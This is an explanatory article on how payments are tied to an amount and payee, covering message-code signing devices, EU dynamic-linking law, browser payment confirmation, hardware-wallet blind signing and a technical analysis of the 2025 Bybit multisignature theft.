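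With a chipTAN device or a scanner, the customer must enter each payment and then check it. *What You Enter Is What You Sign* (Kiljan, Vranken and Van Eekelen, 2014) proposed that the customer enter the account number and amount directly into the trusted device. The device would protect these details from then on, so the customer would not need to check them later.

They gave two reasons. First, people are unreliable at comparing numbers. In an experiment by Alzomai and others, about a fifth of the participants missed altered account numbers. Second, people skip the check because they can complete the payment without it. Kiljan and colleagues think the natural way to use a system should be the secure way, and that customers naturally express what they want by entering it.

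In the 2014 design, the device signed what the customer typed and sent the result to the computer by acting as a keyboard. This required a connection that some computers and phones could not provide, and it gave attackers another way to reach the device. The follow-up case study in 2016 replaced the connection with a "message code" that the customer copies by hand. Unlike an ordinary confirmation code, a message code contains the payment details.

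The case study used a payment of 123,456.78 euros to the fictional Dutch account NL76 SIMB 0759 5958 79. The device shortens these details by removing everything the bank can restore. It drops the country code because the system handles only domestic payments. It also drops the bank code and the two check digits, because Dutch banks can work out the payee's bank from the account number and recalculate the check digits. This leaves the account number, 759595879, which fits into 30 bits, and the amount in cents, 12345678, which fits into 27.

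The device then computes a message authentication code from these 57 bits, a secret key and a counter that increases with every payment. It keeps 23 bits of the result, which makes 80 bits in total. Each letter or digit in the message code represents 5 bits, so the customer has to copy 16 characters:

swpy-58n6-gnuz-q3gq

The bank turns the characters back into bits, reads the account number and amount, and repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and the counter. If malware has replaced the account number, the results differ and the bank rejects the payment. It also rejects a code the customer has copied wrongly. An attacker could try to guess the 23 bits, but if the bank allows ten attempts, the chance of success is about 0.00012%.

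The drawback for the customer is a longer code. This device produces 16 characters that mix letters and digits, while an ordinary reader produces up to eight digits. Kiljan and colleagues also considered codes of 25 digits or nine short words. The customer has to type the payment on a small device, which needs letter keys to accept a whole IBAN, but no longer has to type the account number and amount into the website or compare them afterwards. For phones, the device could display the message code as a QR code for the banking app to scan. The case study did not test whether customers would find any of this easier.

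The method works only if the customer enters the payment. When an online shop supplies the details, the customer still has to check them, and Kiljan and colleagues accept that the older approach may be better in that case. Malware could also falsely report that a payment had failed, leading the customer to make a new code and pay the same person twice. They suggest that banks watch for repeated payments to one account.

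The customer also needs to check the account number against a trustworthy source before typing it in, as Drimer and colleagues had warned about Barclays customers, who typed it into their readers. If the customer opens Anna's invoice on an infected computer, malware can replace her account number on the screen with the stranger's. The customer then types in the stranger's number, and the bank receives it exactly as entered.

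## Dynamic linking: how EU law ties an approval to an amount and a payee

EU law regulates the authentication code and leaves the choice of device to banks. Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2, 2015) requires a bank to apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. For remote payments, such as those made over the internet, Article 97(2) requires the authentication to include elements that "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee", according to the EBA's *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking*, an official answer to a question about the rules.

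The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets out the details and has applied since September 2019. Its preamble rules out requiring a particular technology, so one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods all qualify if they meet the security requirements. The regulation covers every company that carries out payments, but banks are the main case.

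### The four requirements of Article 5

Article 5 of the regulation, headed *Dynamic linking*, contains four requirements:

1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and the payee that the payer agreed to when starting the payment.
3. The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and that payee.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

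NatWest's old card reader would fail this test, because its code did not depend on the amount. ABN-AMRO's USB reader displayed an amount but no payee, so the bank would have to show the customer the payee somewhere else.

A bank can meet the requirement about making the code without meeting the one about accepting it. Its device might calculate the code from the right amount and account number, while its server checks only that the code came from the customer's card, not that it matches the payment about to go out. The last requirement also applies to honest corrections, so a customer who notices a wrong digit in the account number after approving a payment has to approve the corrected payment.

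Article 4 adds rules for codes in general. The bank may accept each code only once and must block further attempts after at most five failures in a row. It must be impossible to forge a code or work out a new one from old ones.

Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and "the information displayed to the payer". This duty lasts from the generation of the code to its use. It matters as much as the code, as SilentBanker showed when it put the original payee's details back on the bank's confirmation page. If the bank in that attack had calculated its password from the amount and account number it received, the password would have been valid for the theft, because those details were already the criminal's. The customer would still have typed it in, because the page showed the original payee. Only a display that the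 malware could not alter would have helped. The regulation sets this as a goal but leaves the bank to work out how to achieve it on equipment that the customer owns.

### A code that fails when the account number changes

The numbers in this example are invented. A customer wants to pay 100 euros to Anna, whose account number is 40217756. The customer's card and the bank share a secret key, and the bank issues the one-time value 58213 for this payment. The customer's device displays the amount and Anna's account number. When the customer agrees, the device calculates a message authentication code from the key, the amount, the account number and the one-time value, and shortens it to six digits, 604915.

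The bank then repeats the calculation with the payment it received. The table shows what happens if that payment is unchanged and if an attacker submits the same code with a different payment.

| Payment the bank receives | Account number | One-time value | Code the bank calculates | Result for 604915 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros to Anna | 40217756 | 58213 | 604915 | Accepted |
| 100 euros to a stranger | 99301184 | 58213 | 187342 | Refused |
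| 5,000 euros to Anna | 40217756 | 58213 | 773058 | Refused |
| 100 euros to Anna, a second time | 40217756 | 58214 | 320676 | Refused |

Malware that has changed the account number to 99301184 needs the code 187342, which it cannot calculate without the key. A single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the bank blocks the customer's access after five failures, five different guesses have a five-in-a-million chance. In practice, "any change" has a tiny exception, because two payments can happen to share a six-digit code.

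If the malware instead changes the payment before the details reach the device, the device and the bank both calculate 187342, so their codes match. The code is specific to the payee shown on the device, and the law treats that as the payee the customer agreed to. Whether the customer did agree depends on whether they noticed that 99301184 was not Anna's number.

### How much of the account number the code must cover

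The EBA publishes answers to questions from banks, supervisors and industry groups about how to apply these rules. One question was about devices that have only number keys. An IBAN often contains letters, so such a device cannot calculate a code from all of it, and the questioner asked whether using only the digits would be enough.

The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* answers that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, and that an IBAN is only one possibility. The code may cover a meaningful part of the IBAN, "or none at all", as long as it meets the four requirements.

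A code can be specific to a payee without containing any part of the IBAN. For example, the bank could pick a random number, store it with the full payment details, and send both to the customer. If any of the stored details changed, the bank would cancel the number. The EBA has confirmed that the code does not have to come from the payer's device, and that the bank can generate it at any stage before the customer finally authorises the payment.

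A random number is weaker evidence in a dispute than a code calculated from the payment. An expert who has the key can repeat the calculation and show which amount and account number that code belonged to. A random number can be tied to a payment only through the records of the bank, which is a party to the dispute.

A code that covers only part of the account number must still become invalid if the payee changes. NatWest's code, which covered only the last four digits, would fail this requirement, because about one account number in 10,000 ends in the same four digits as Anna's. Leaving out only the letters of an IBAN is much safer, because the two check digits near the start depend partly on the letters, so changing the letters usually changes the check digits too.

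### Batches and amounts nobody knows yet

A company may approve its whole payroll with one code. Article 5 requires this code to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code had to be specific to every IBAN, since a batch file might contain thousands. The EBA answered yes in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*. If anyone changes, adds or deletes an IBAN, the code must become invalid.

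The bank can do this easily by hashing the whole list and including the hash in the calculation of the code. The code for a list of 2,000 salaries is then no longer than the code for a single payment.

Showing 2,000 payees to a person is harder. Another questioner pointed out that it would be impractical to make the payer aware of each one during approval. According to the EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer "should be able to check the payees list" if they wish. For batches, then, a payer counts as "aware" of the payees if they had the chance to look them up, so a payroll clerk who approves the total without opening the list has met the legal standard.

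These two answers protect against different attacks. Linking the code to every IBAN stops someone who alters the list after the clerk has approved it. It would not have stopped RedTeam's attack on chipTAN's collective transfers. Malware replaced the account numbers before the bank received them, so the code would have covered the attacker's IBANs. To discover that attack, the customer would have had to read the list on a screen the malware could not alter, and the EBA does not say in its answer where the list must appear. The duty to protect displayed information presumably applies to the list, but thousands of payees do not fit on a card reader's screen.

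Sometimes the final amount is unknown when the customer approves the payment. A hotel may ask the customer's bank to block 300 euros on a card at booking and charge the actual bill later. The code must then be specific to the amount the customer agreed to have blocked. The regulation's preamble describes this as the maximum amount the payer has consented to, so the customer approves a limit instead of an exact payment.

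### Phones that do everything, and payments without a code

A separate signing device offers the best protection against an infected computer, but the regulation does not require one. Article 9 allows a customer to enter and approve a payment on the same "multi-purpose device", such as a phone or tablet. The bank must then reduce the risk from a compromised device. It has to run the software in separate secure environments, check that nobody has altered the software or the device, and limit the damage if somebody has.

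When the EBA consulted on the rules, one respondent doubted that this could work without specially protected hardware. The submission, *Response to discussion on RTS on strong customer authentication and secure communication*, discusses a bank that sends the payee's name and account number, the amount and a code to the customer's phone. It argues that this is insecure for payments made on that phone, because the two proofs of identity would no longer be independent. In 2015, researchers demonstrated the danger by altering a payment made with two apps on one phone.

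Phones have an advantage over the computers that SilentBanker infected, because their operating systems normally keep each app from accessing the others' data and screens. But if malware gets past that separation, the customer has no second display on which to notice a changed payment. The regulation permits this risk, and customers can pay without carrying a card reader.

Many payments need no code, because Article 5 applies only where the bank uses strong customer authentication, and the European Commission made several exemptions from that requirement. A bank may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if such payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. A bank that counts payments instead of adding them up could let through five payments of 30 euros, or 150 euros in total.

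Banks may also exempt payments that their monitoring systems rate as low-risk. A bank that does this must keep its fraud rate below a set level and stop using the exemption if the rate exceeds that level for two quarters in a row. Even a bank that uses no exemptions must monitor payments for fraud, taking into account factors such as the amount and signs of malware. Detecting a changed payment therefore does not depend only on the customer.

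Other exemptions let one approval cover later payments. If a customer approves a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as monthly rent, only the first needs authentication. Customers can also keep a list of trusted payees and pay them without authentication.

The bank must authenticate a customer who adds a payee to the list, but Article 5 covers only payments. As worded, it does not require the code for adding a payee to depend on the payee's account number. If a bank used an ordinary one-time code, malware could put the stranger on the list in Anna's place, and later payments to the stranger could go out without any code. A cautious bank would link the code to the account number anyway.

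### Checking the name against the account number

Linking a code to an account number does little to protect a customer who does not know whose account it is. If the customer copies a stranger's IBAN from an altered invoice, the bank can meet all four requirements of Article 5 and still send the money to the stranger.

Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name with the IBAN before they send a transfer in euros. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the Bank of Portugal's service ran the check on 404 million payments in its first year. In the invoice example, the customer enters "Anna" with somebody else's IBAN. The bank warns that the two do not match, but the customer can still go ahead.

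The check covers something that no signing device can verify by itself. A device can show an account number accurately, but the record of who holds the account is kept by the account holder's bank.

Checking the payee's name against the IBAN is less effective against malware in the browser. The malware can replace both Anna's name and her account number with those of a money mule, and the bank will find that they match. If the malware changes only the number, the bank detects a mismatch, but the malware can hide a warning shown on the infected computer. The customer needs to see the result of the check, or at least the payee's name, on a display that the malware does not control.

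A match also does not mean that the payee is honest. A fraudster who persuades a customer to make a transfer can supply the account holder's real name along with the IBAN and invent a reason for sending money to that account.

### The Payment Services Regulation and PSD3

The EU is about to replace PSD2 with two laws, the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive, PSD3. Member states must write a directive into national law, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to the final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), countries had implemented and enforced PSD2 differently, and the Commission's review of it had found a worrying rise in new types of fraud.

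In November 2025, negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a deal on payment services, which the European Parliament announced in *Payment services deal*. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, as Berryman reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the PSR on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to hold the final vote on 14 December.

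Neither text is law yet. If Parliament agrees, they will enter into force on the twentieth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. The PSR will apply 21 months after that, except for its rules on checking payees' names, which will apply after 27 months. If the texts were published in January 2027, the main rules would apply from October or November 2028 and the name-checking rules from April or May 2029. Until then, Article 97 and the 2018 regulation remain in force.

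The rules on strong customer authentication will move into the PSR, according to PwC Legal (2026). The EBA must write new technical standards, most of them within 12 to 18 months of the PSR's entry into force. Banks will therefore have to wait for some of the detail that Article 5 now provides.

The PSR will extend the name check to all credit transfers, and a bank that performs it wrongly will have to refund the money. A bank will also have to refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as the bank, for instance by faking its telephone number, and persuades a customer to make a payment, even if the payment's code was correct. The customer must report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer, and it has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal.

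In such a case the customer approved the right amount for the right account, so dynamic linking worked as designed. The refund moves the loss to the bank, which gives the bank a reason to look for other ways to stop the payment. But the refund rule is narrow. The Portugal Brief notes that it does not cover a customer who pays a stranger posing as a police officer, an investment adviser or a relative on WhatsApp.

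Customers will also be able to set a maximum amount for each payment or for a period. If a customer raises the limit by app or telephone, the change will normally take effect only after four hours. The delay gives customers time to reconsider if a fraudster has persuaded them to raise the limit. Customers can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also subject to the delay.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

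An online shop's page normally displays the price, so a dishonest or hacked shop could display 100 euros and request 5,000 from the customer's bank. One remedy is for the bank to show the payment in its own app. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is working on another, in which the customer's browser displays the amount and the payee.

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* is a specification for a browser function that a website can call during a payment. Its aims include producing cryptographic evidence that the user has confirmed the details. A payment proceeds as follows:

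1. The website gives the browser the amount, the payee and a one-time value from the bank.
2. The browser displays the amount and the payee in a window of its own, which the website cannot redraw.
3. The customer confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN. This unlocks an authenticator, which is a security key or a chip in the phone or computer that holds a private key.
4. The authenticator signs the payment details together with the one-time value.
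5. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the signed details with the payment it has received.

A dishonest shop might display a price of 100 euros but try to charge 5,000. If it gives the browser the true amount, the browser shows 5,000 euros in its own window, and a customer who reads it can refuse to sign. If it gives the browser the false amount, the customer signs for 100 euros, and a bank that checks the signed amount will refuse to pay 5,000. W3C presents this signature as a way to meet the EU's requirement of dynamic linking. The shop can send it to the bank through existing systems such as 3-D Secure, which card companies use to authenticate online purchases.

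The window can also identify the payee by name or web address, which a shopper is more likely to recognise than an IBAN. The bank still has to check that the name belongs to the business that will receive the money.

As of May 2026, only Chrome and Edge supported the function, according to *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024). The version that W3C (2026) published in July was still a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a stage before a finished standard, and work continues. Participants from Google, Visa, American Express and Netflix are listed in the minutes of a March meeting, W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). At that meeting, Google's Darwin Yang presented an addition that lets a website check which parts of the function a browser supports.

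Secure Payment Confirmation protects customers from the shop's page but relies on the browser, where SilentBanker and Zeus operated. Malware that controls the browser could display a payment of 100 euros while sending the authenticator a hash of the details of a 5,000-euro payment. The authenticator receives only the hash that the browser computes, so it would sign the larger payment too. Most authenticators have no screen, so the customer cannot check what the private key is about to sign.

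## Blind signing: why a hardware wallet may not show what it signs

A hardware wallet is a small device that holds a cryptocurrency owner's private key and, unlike most authenticators, has a screen. Anyone with the key can spend the owner's money, so the key never leaves the device. The owner prepares a transaction on a computer, checks it on the device's screen, and presses a button to make the device sign it. *SmartOTPs* (2018), a design for protecting crypto wallets, requires a device with a display because malware could alter what the computer shows.

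The signed transaction goes to a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and no bank can recall the payment. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) warn that because blockchain transactions are irreversible, a single misunderstanding can cause serious losses.

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a transaction can also run a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. Some smart contracts exchange currencies or arrange loans. A multisignature wallet is a smart contract that holds money and releases it only after a set number of people have signed with separate keys. If a company requires three signatures, a thief who steals one key can't take the money.

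A bank's signing device needs to display only an amount and a payee. But anyone can write a smart contract with new functions, so a hardware wallet may receive instructions that its makers never anticipated. If the wallet cannot show those instructions in a form the owner understands, the owner has to either refuse or sign blindly.

### Decoding a token transfer by hand

Suppose the customer wants to pay Anna 100 USDC, a token worth about one US dollar. A smart contract records how much USDC each person owns, and the customer pays Anna by calling the contract's "transfer" function. The call consists of 68 bytes, known as calldata. Here they are with an invented address for Anna, and with spaces to make them easier to read:

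```
a9059cbb
00000000 00000000 00000000 4f2a91c0 7b3e5d68 80a1c2e4 9f7705b6 d3e81a2c
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 05f5e100
```

This is hexadecimal notation, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Two characters make one byte.

The first line selects the function. Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification* defines these four bytes as the start of the hash of the text "transfer(address,uint256)". The text contains the function's name and the types of its two inputs, an address and a whole number. Nobody can reverse a hash, so a device can recognise the function only if it already has the name.

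The second line is Anna's address, which has 20 bytes, with zeros in front to make 32.

The third line is the amount, 5f5e100, which is hexadecimal for 100,000,000. Token contracts store amounts as whole numbers, and a separate setting gives the number of decimal places. USDC has six, so the device has to divide by a million to get 100. If the token had 18 decimal places, the same bytes would mean 0.0000000001.

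The calldata doesn't include the name USDC or the number of decimal places. The device has to identify the token from the address of the contract to call, which is in another field of the transaction. The contract may not provide these details either, because *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), the standard for such tokens, makes the name, symbol and decimals optional.

Even the function's name can mislead. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans point out in *EIP 712* that in contracts for unique items, the number in the same "transfer" call is an item's ID, not an amount. An attacker can also write a contract whose "transfer" function does something else, as in the theft from Bybit.

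Another standard function, "approve", also takes an address and a number. It lets whoever controls that address withdraw the owner's tokens later, up to the stated amount, but moves none immediately. An owner who mistook this call for a payment could lose money long after signing it.

### What the screen shows without the decoding

The table shows how the payment to Anna might appear on devices that can decode more or less of it.

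| What the device can decode | What it can display |
|---|---|
| The function, its inputs and the token | Send 100 USDC to 4f2a91c0…d3e81a2c |
| The function and its inputs | transfer, 4f2a91c0…d3e81a2c, 100000000 |
| Only the outer fields of the transaction | 0 ETH to the USDC contract, "Data Present" |
| Nothing | A hash of 64 characters |

*Blind Signing* (2026), by the hardware wallet maker Ledger, includes "Data Present" among its examples of generic messages. The zero is correct because the transaction sends no ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. If malware replaced Anna's address with a stranger's, the third display would not change, and the fourth would change from one random-looking string to another.

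In these cases the failure is in rendering, the step that should turn the transaction's bytes into something the owner can read. The display is trustworthy, and the signature is sound because it covers every byte.

The information a hardware wallet uses to display a transaction must also be trustworthy. If a computer could send the device the wrong number of decimal places for USDC, eight instead of six, a transfer of 10,000 USDC would appear as 100. Ledger's app for the Hedera blockchain received the number of decimal places separately from the data it would sign, and Ledger's developers warned that an attacker could use this to shift the decimal point. *HIP-31*, a proposal for Hedera, responded to this danger.

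A hardware wallet can sign something other than what its screen shows. *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* (Faridi, August 2026) describes how a malicious application could send competing commands to Ledger's Ethereum app while the owner was reviewing a transaction. The data waiting for signature could then change while the screen still showed the original. OneKey, a rival company, reproduced the attack on an old version of the app. Ledger had already fixed the flaw and said that no user had been hacked, according to *OneKey 'hacked' already-patched Ledger app* (Lyon, 2026).

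In October, Ledger confirmed that someone had tampered with wallets linked to a reseller. Researchers found implants that could expose an owner's recovery phrase, a list of words that restores the private key (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports*). A thief with that phrase can move the funds without the owner's approval. Blind signing puts owners at risk even when their devices work as designed.

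### Why the device cannot decode most contracts

The first hardware wallets handled simple transfers, which were easy to display. When complex smart contracts became popular, manufacturers let owners sign calls that the devices could not decode, according to Bankless, a crypto news outlet. Otherwise, those owners could not have used the new services.

Ledger devices have a setting that allows blind signing, first called "Contract Data" and later "Blind signing". ENS's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells Ledger users to switch it on before using ENS, a service that registers readable names for addresses. Every device update switches it off. In February 2026, the trading service Matcha was still telling Ledger users to enable it. Owners who follow such instructions get used to approving unreadable screens from honest services, and a malicious call produces much the same screen.

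The device needs information about the contract being called to decode the call. Ledger offered dedicated apps for some services, but developers had to build and maintain them, and many preferred to spend the money on new features. *Implement EIP-7730 today*, an article by the security company Trail of Bits, reports fewer than 200 dedicated Ledger apps in June 2025. Many of those were simple wallets, and major financial services were missing.

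A contract's ABI, a published list of its functions and their input types, provides only part of the information a wallet needs to explain a transaction. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, note that developers choose function names for other developers and that the same type of whole number can stand for a percentage or a date. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* warns that a malicious contract's developer can also publish a deceptive ABI. Another option is to simulate the transaction and show how the owner's balances would change. But Ledger points out that a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can then look like a total loss, because the simulation does not show the money arriving there.

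The devices also have little room for such information. Ledger's Nano S had 320 KB of storage, and its operating system and a few main apps filled nearly all of it, according to The Block's *Memory constraints behind Ledger’s decision to end Nano S software support*. Much of the Ethereum app was a list of tokens, and Ledger halved the app's size by moving the list off the device. The screens are small too, and even the short payment to Anna takes up 136 characters in raw form.

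Contracts can call other contracts, so one call's data may contain another call. A device that recognises the outer function can display its name but still show the inner call as a block of bytes. If the outer function simply carries out the inner call, the owner learns almost nothing from its name.

### Structured data and EIP-712

Owners also sign messages that are not transactions, for example to log in to a service or to give a permission that someone else will submit to the blockchain later. Wallets used to display many of these messages as unreadable strings of hexadecimal characters.

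In Ethereum's early design, a message could consist of the same bytes as a transaction, so a signature on the message was also valid for the transaction. Developers fixed this by adding the same prefix to every message before hashing it. The Barclays reader had a similar flaw, since it gave the same code for a challenge and a £0 payment.

EIP-712, the standard by Bloemen and colleagues, also makes the contents of a message readable. The application sends the wallet a list of named fields with their types and values, and the wallet can display them. The hash to be signed is built up in four steps:

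1. The wallet hashes the description of the fields, such as "Mail(address from,address to,string contents)".
2. It hashes that result together with the values in the fields, which gives the message hash.
3. It hashes details of the application, such as its name and the address of its contract, which gives the domain hash.
4. It hashes a fixed two-byte prefix, the domain hash and the message hash together, and signs the result.

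The domain hash prevents a signature for one application from working in another that uses the same fields. The standard does not stop anyone from submitting the same signed message twice, so each application has to guard against that itself.

The fields are easier to read than one long string, but their values are still raw. In Trail of Bits' example of a token exchange, the owner would see "amountOut: 800000000" and "deadline: 1715157000". The owner has to work out that the first means 800 USDC and convert the second, a count of seconds, into a date.

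### How Safe collects signatures

Bybit was a customer of Safe, a widely used multisignature wallet. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how Safe works. One signer proposes a transaction on Safe's website and signs it. A server stores the proposal, and the website shows it to the other signers. Once enough of them have signed, anyone can submit the transaction with its signatures to the blockchain.

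Each signer approves an EIP-712 message with ten fields. If the company's Safe were paying Anna, they would contain:

- **to:** the address of the USDC contract
- **value:** 0, because the payment is not in ether
- **data:** the 68 bytes of calldata
- **operation:** 0, for an ordinary call
- **nonce:** the transaction's number in the wallet's sequence, which prevents anyone from using the signatures twice
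- **five fields about fees:** normally all zero

Anna's address and the amount are inside "data". EIP-712 describes that field only as a string of bytes, so a device that supports the standard can display the bytes but has no instructions for decoding the call they contain. In Qin and Duan's survey of 50 people, 78% checked the token amount in signing requests and 71% checked the recipient's address. A signer who looked for these in "value" and "to" would find zero and the address of a contract.

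"Operation" can be just as misleading. If it is 1 instead of 0, the wallet runs another contract's code as though it were its own. That code can then change the wallet's stored settings, and the company can lose everything in the wallet.

Some devices cannot display the fields and show only the domain hash and the message hash. Snake Charmers' *web3.py Patterns*, a developer guide, warns against signing a bare hash, because nobody can tell by looking at it whether the message is harmless or lets an attacker take the signer's tokens.

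### Checking the hash independently

A signer can still find out what such a hash stands for by calculating it separately. engn33r, Piña and colleagues, in *Verifying Multisig Transactions*, describe the procedure in a guide published by the Security Alliance. For the payment to Anna, the signer would:

1. Decode the calldata with a separate tool and check Anna's address and the amount against a source other than Safe's website.
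2. Enter the transaction's fields into a program that calculates the hashes. The Security Alliance considers a program on the signer's own computer safer than a web page.
3. Compare the results with the hashes on the hardware wallet's screen, and sign only if they match.

The first step matters because matching hashes prove only that the device will sign the fields the signer entered. Suppose malware has altered Safe's page to show a payment to Anna while the underlying data specifies a payment to a stranger. If the signer copies that data into the program without decoding it, the hashes will match even though the money will go to the stranger. According to the instructions for *safe-tx-hashes-util*, one of these programs, signers should copy the calldata from their wallet software rather than use the copy button on Safe's website, and decode it independently.

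The person who submits the signed transaction has to check it again. If their device can't decode the transaction, the screen shows the raw data of a call to Safe's "execTransaction" function, with the payment to Anna inside.

Safe tells customers not to sign anything they cannot verify, and to check all ten fields on the device if it supports EIP-712. Under a signing procedure on Ethereum's notes site, signers must also compare three hashes and avoid signing a transaction whose number is far ahead in the sequence, because the signature stays valid until the wallet reaches that number.

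Trail of Bits estimates that a rigorous check across several devices takes several minutes per transaction, and doubts that more than a few users do it routinely. The check is also dull, and it makes no difference when the transaction is legitimate. Requiring more signatures does not solve this, because the signers usually look at the same website. If all three signers at the company trust an altered page and skip the check, the attacker gets three valid signatures.

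## The Bybit theft of 2025 and the Binance theft of 2026

On 21 February 2025, thieves used an altered page of this kind to take about $1.46 billion, including 401,347 ether, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, whose private keys stay off the internet. The wallet was a Safe that required at least three signatures. The thieves did not need to steal any keys because the keyholders signed the transaction themselves.

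The FBI blamed the Bybit theft on the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. In October 2026, investigators also blamed North Korean hackers for a theft more than four times as large, from Binance. In the Binance theft, software produced the signatures without anyone looking at a screen.

### How the thieves altered Safe's website

The thieves broke into Safe's systems, not Bybit's. Early in February 2025 they tricked a Safe developer and took over his work computer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack* reports that he had downloaded a software project, named after a stock investment simulator, that contacted a malicious site.

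The thieves stole temporary credentials from the developer's computer for the Amazon cloud account that hosted Safe's website. The credentials came from a session in which he had already logged in, so the thieves bypassed the account's multi-factor authentication. Banking Trojans had exploited the same weakness by acting after the customer logged in. The thieves worked in the account from 5 to 17 February and kept to the developer's normal hours to avoid attention.

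On 19 February, at 15:29 UTC, the attackers apparently replaced a file of JavaScript, the code that a website sends to a visitor's browser, according to forensic findings reported in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability* (Richardson, 2025). From then on, everyone who opened the site received the new file. Other customers noticed nothing, because the added code acted only if the wallet's address was on a short list that included Bybit's cold wallet.

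Two days later, Bybit's signers set out to move ether from the cold wallet to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. Rivas and colleagues worked out from the altered file what happened in each signer's browser:

1. The code recognised the cold wallet and saved a copy of the intended transfer.
2. It replaced several fields of the transaction and sent the altered version to be signed.
3. The signer approved it.
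4. The code put the original fields back, kept the signature, and passed both on to Safe's server.

The table compares a normal transfer of ether with the transaction that the code substituted.

| Field | Normal transfer | Substituted transaction |
|---|---|---|
| to | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract written by the thieves |
| value | The amount of ether | 0 |
| data | Empty | 68 bytes of calldata |
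| operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, which runs the contract's code as the wallet's own |

Nobody has published a picture of the signers' screens, so Rivas and colleagues inferred what the screens showed. After the last step, Safe's server held the intended transfer and a signature for a different transaction. The other signers' pages loaded the proposal from that server, so they presumably displayed the intended transfer. In any case, the thieves controlled the page's code and could have made it display anything.

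The server should not have accepted a signature that did not match the data, and Safe has since added a check for this. The check alone would not have been enough, because the thieves could have sent the server their real transaction and used the altered page to disguise it.

The thieves restored the website two minutes after the theft. Investigators still found the malicious code in copies that the Chrome browser had saved, as Sikder reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025).

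### A transfer of zero tokens

The substituted calldata began with a9059cbb, the code for the standard "transfer" function, so it looked like a harmless instruction to send 0 tokens to an address beginning with bdd077f6. But the thieves had written the contract that received the call, and its "transfer" function did not transfer anything.

A Safe wallet consists of two contracts. One holds the money, and the other contains the rules, such as how many signatures a payment needs. The contract with the money keeps the address of the contract with the rules in its first storage slot, and runs whatever code is at that address.

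The thieves' function wrote the transfer's "recipient" into the first storage slot. Normally this would have affected only the thieves' own contract, but because "operation" was 1, the function ran as part of Bybit's wallet and overwrote the wallet's slot. The slot now held the address beginning with bdd077f6, which belonged to another of the thieves' contracts, and that contract now supplied the wallet's rules.

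No money had moved yet. Bybit's signers still had their keys, but the wallet no longer required their signatures. The thieves then withdrew everything in it.

They had even submitted the signed transaction to the blockchain themselves. Safe lets anyone do this, and signatures sent to its server are public.

### Why three signatures gave no independent check

Requiring three signatures protects a company against one stolen key or one dishonest employee. It protects against a false display only if the signers do not all rely on the same display.

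All of Bybit's signers used Safe's website, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*. Using separate computers did not protect them, because each computer downloaded the same altered file. The file also contained fixed values for the substituted fields, so each signer's browser inserted the same contract and calldata, and the three signatures were valid for the same transaction.

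In the banking experiment by Alzomai and others, about a fifth of participants missed an altered account number. Suppose three signers each had a one-in-five chance of missing a change that their screens displayed correctly. If they checked independently, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). If all three read the same false page, checking carefully would not help, because the page doesn't show the change.

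Their hardware wallets could have provided an independent check, since they received the substituted transaction. But none of the devices decoded the call. At best, they could list the transaction's fields, with the call shown as a string of bytes. Rivas and colleagues compared a normal request with the substituted one and found them easy to confuse, even though some fields differed.

Trail of Bits places the Bybit theft in a pattern that began the year before, with thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital. In each case the attackers targeted people and procedures and did not need a flaw in smart contract code, so auditing that code more carefully would not have helped much.

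### Whose fault it was

Bybit announced that the thieves had used a Safe developer's credentials to "totally deceive signers into approving a malicious transaction". It had hired two security companies, Sygnia and Verichains, and neither found any sign of a break-in at Bybit. According to DL News, Sygnia's report suggested that the root cause was "malicious code originating from Safe Wallet's infrastructure".

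Safe did not dispute this. Its own report, summarised in CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*, also traced the attack to a compromised developer machine. But Safe pointed out that Sygnia had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or source code. That finding matters to other Safe customers, whose money depends on those contracts, but it was less use to Bybit because its signers had to reach the contracts through the website.

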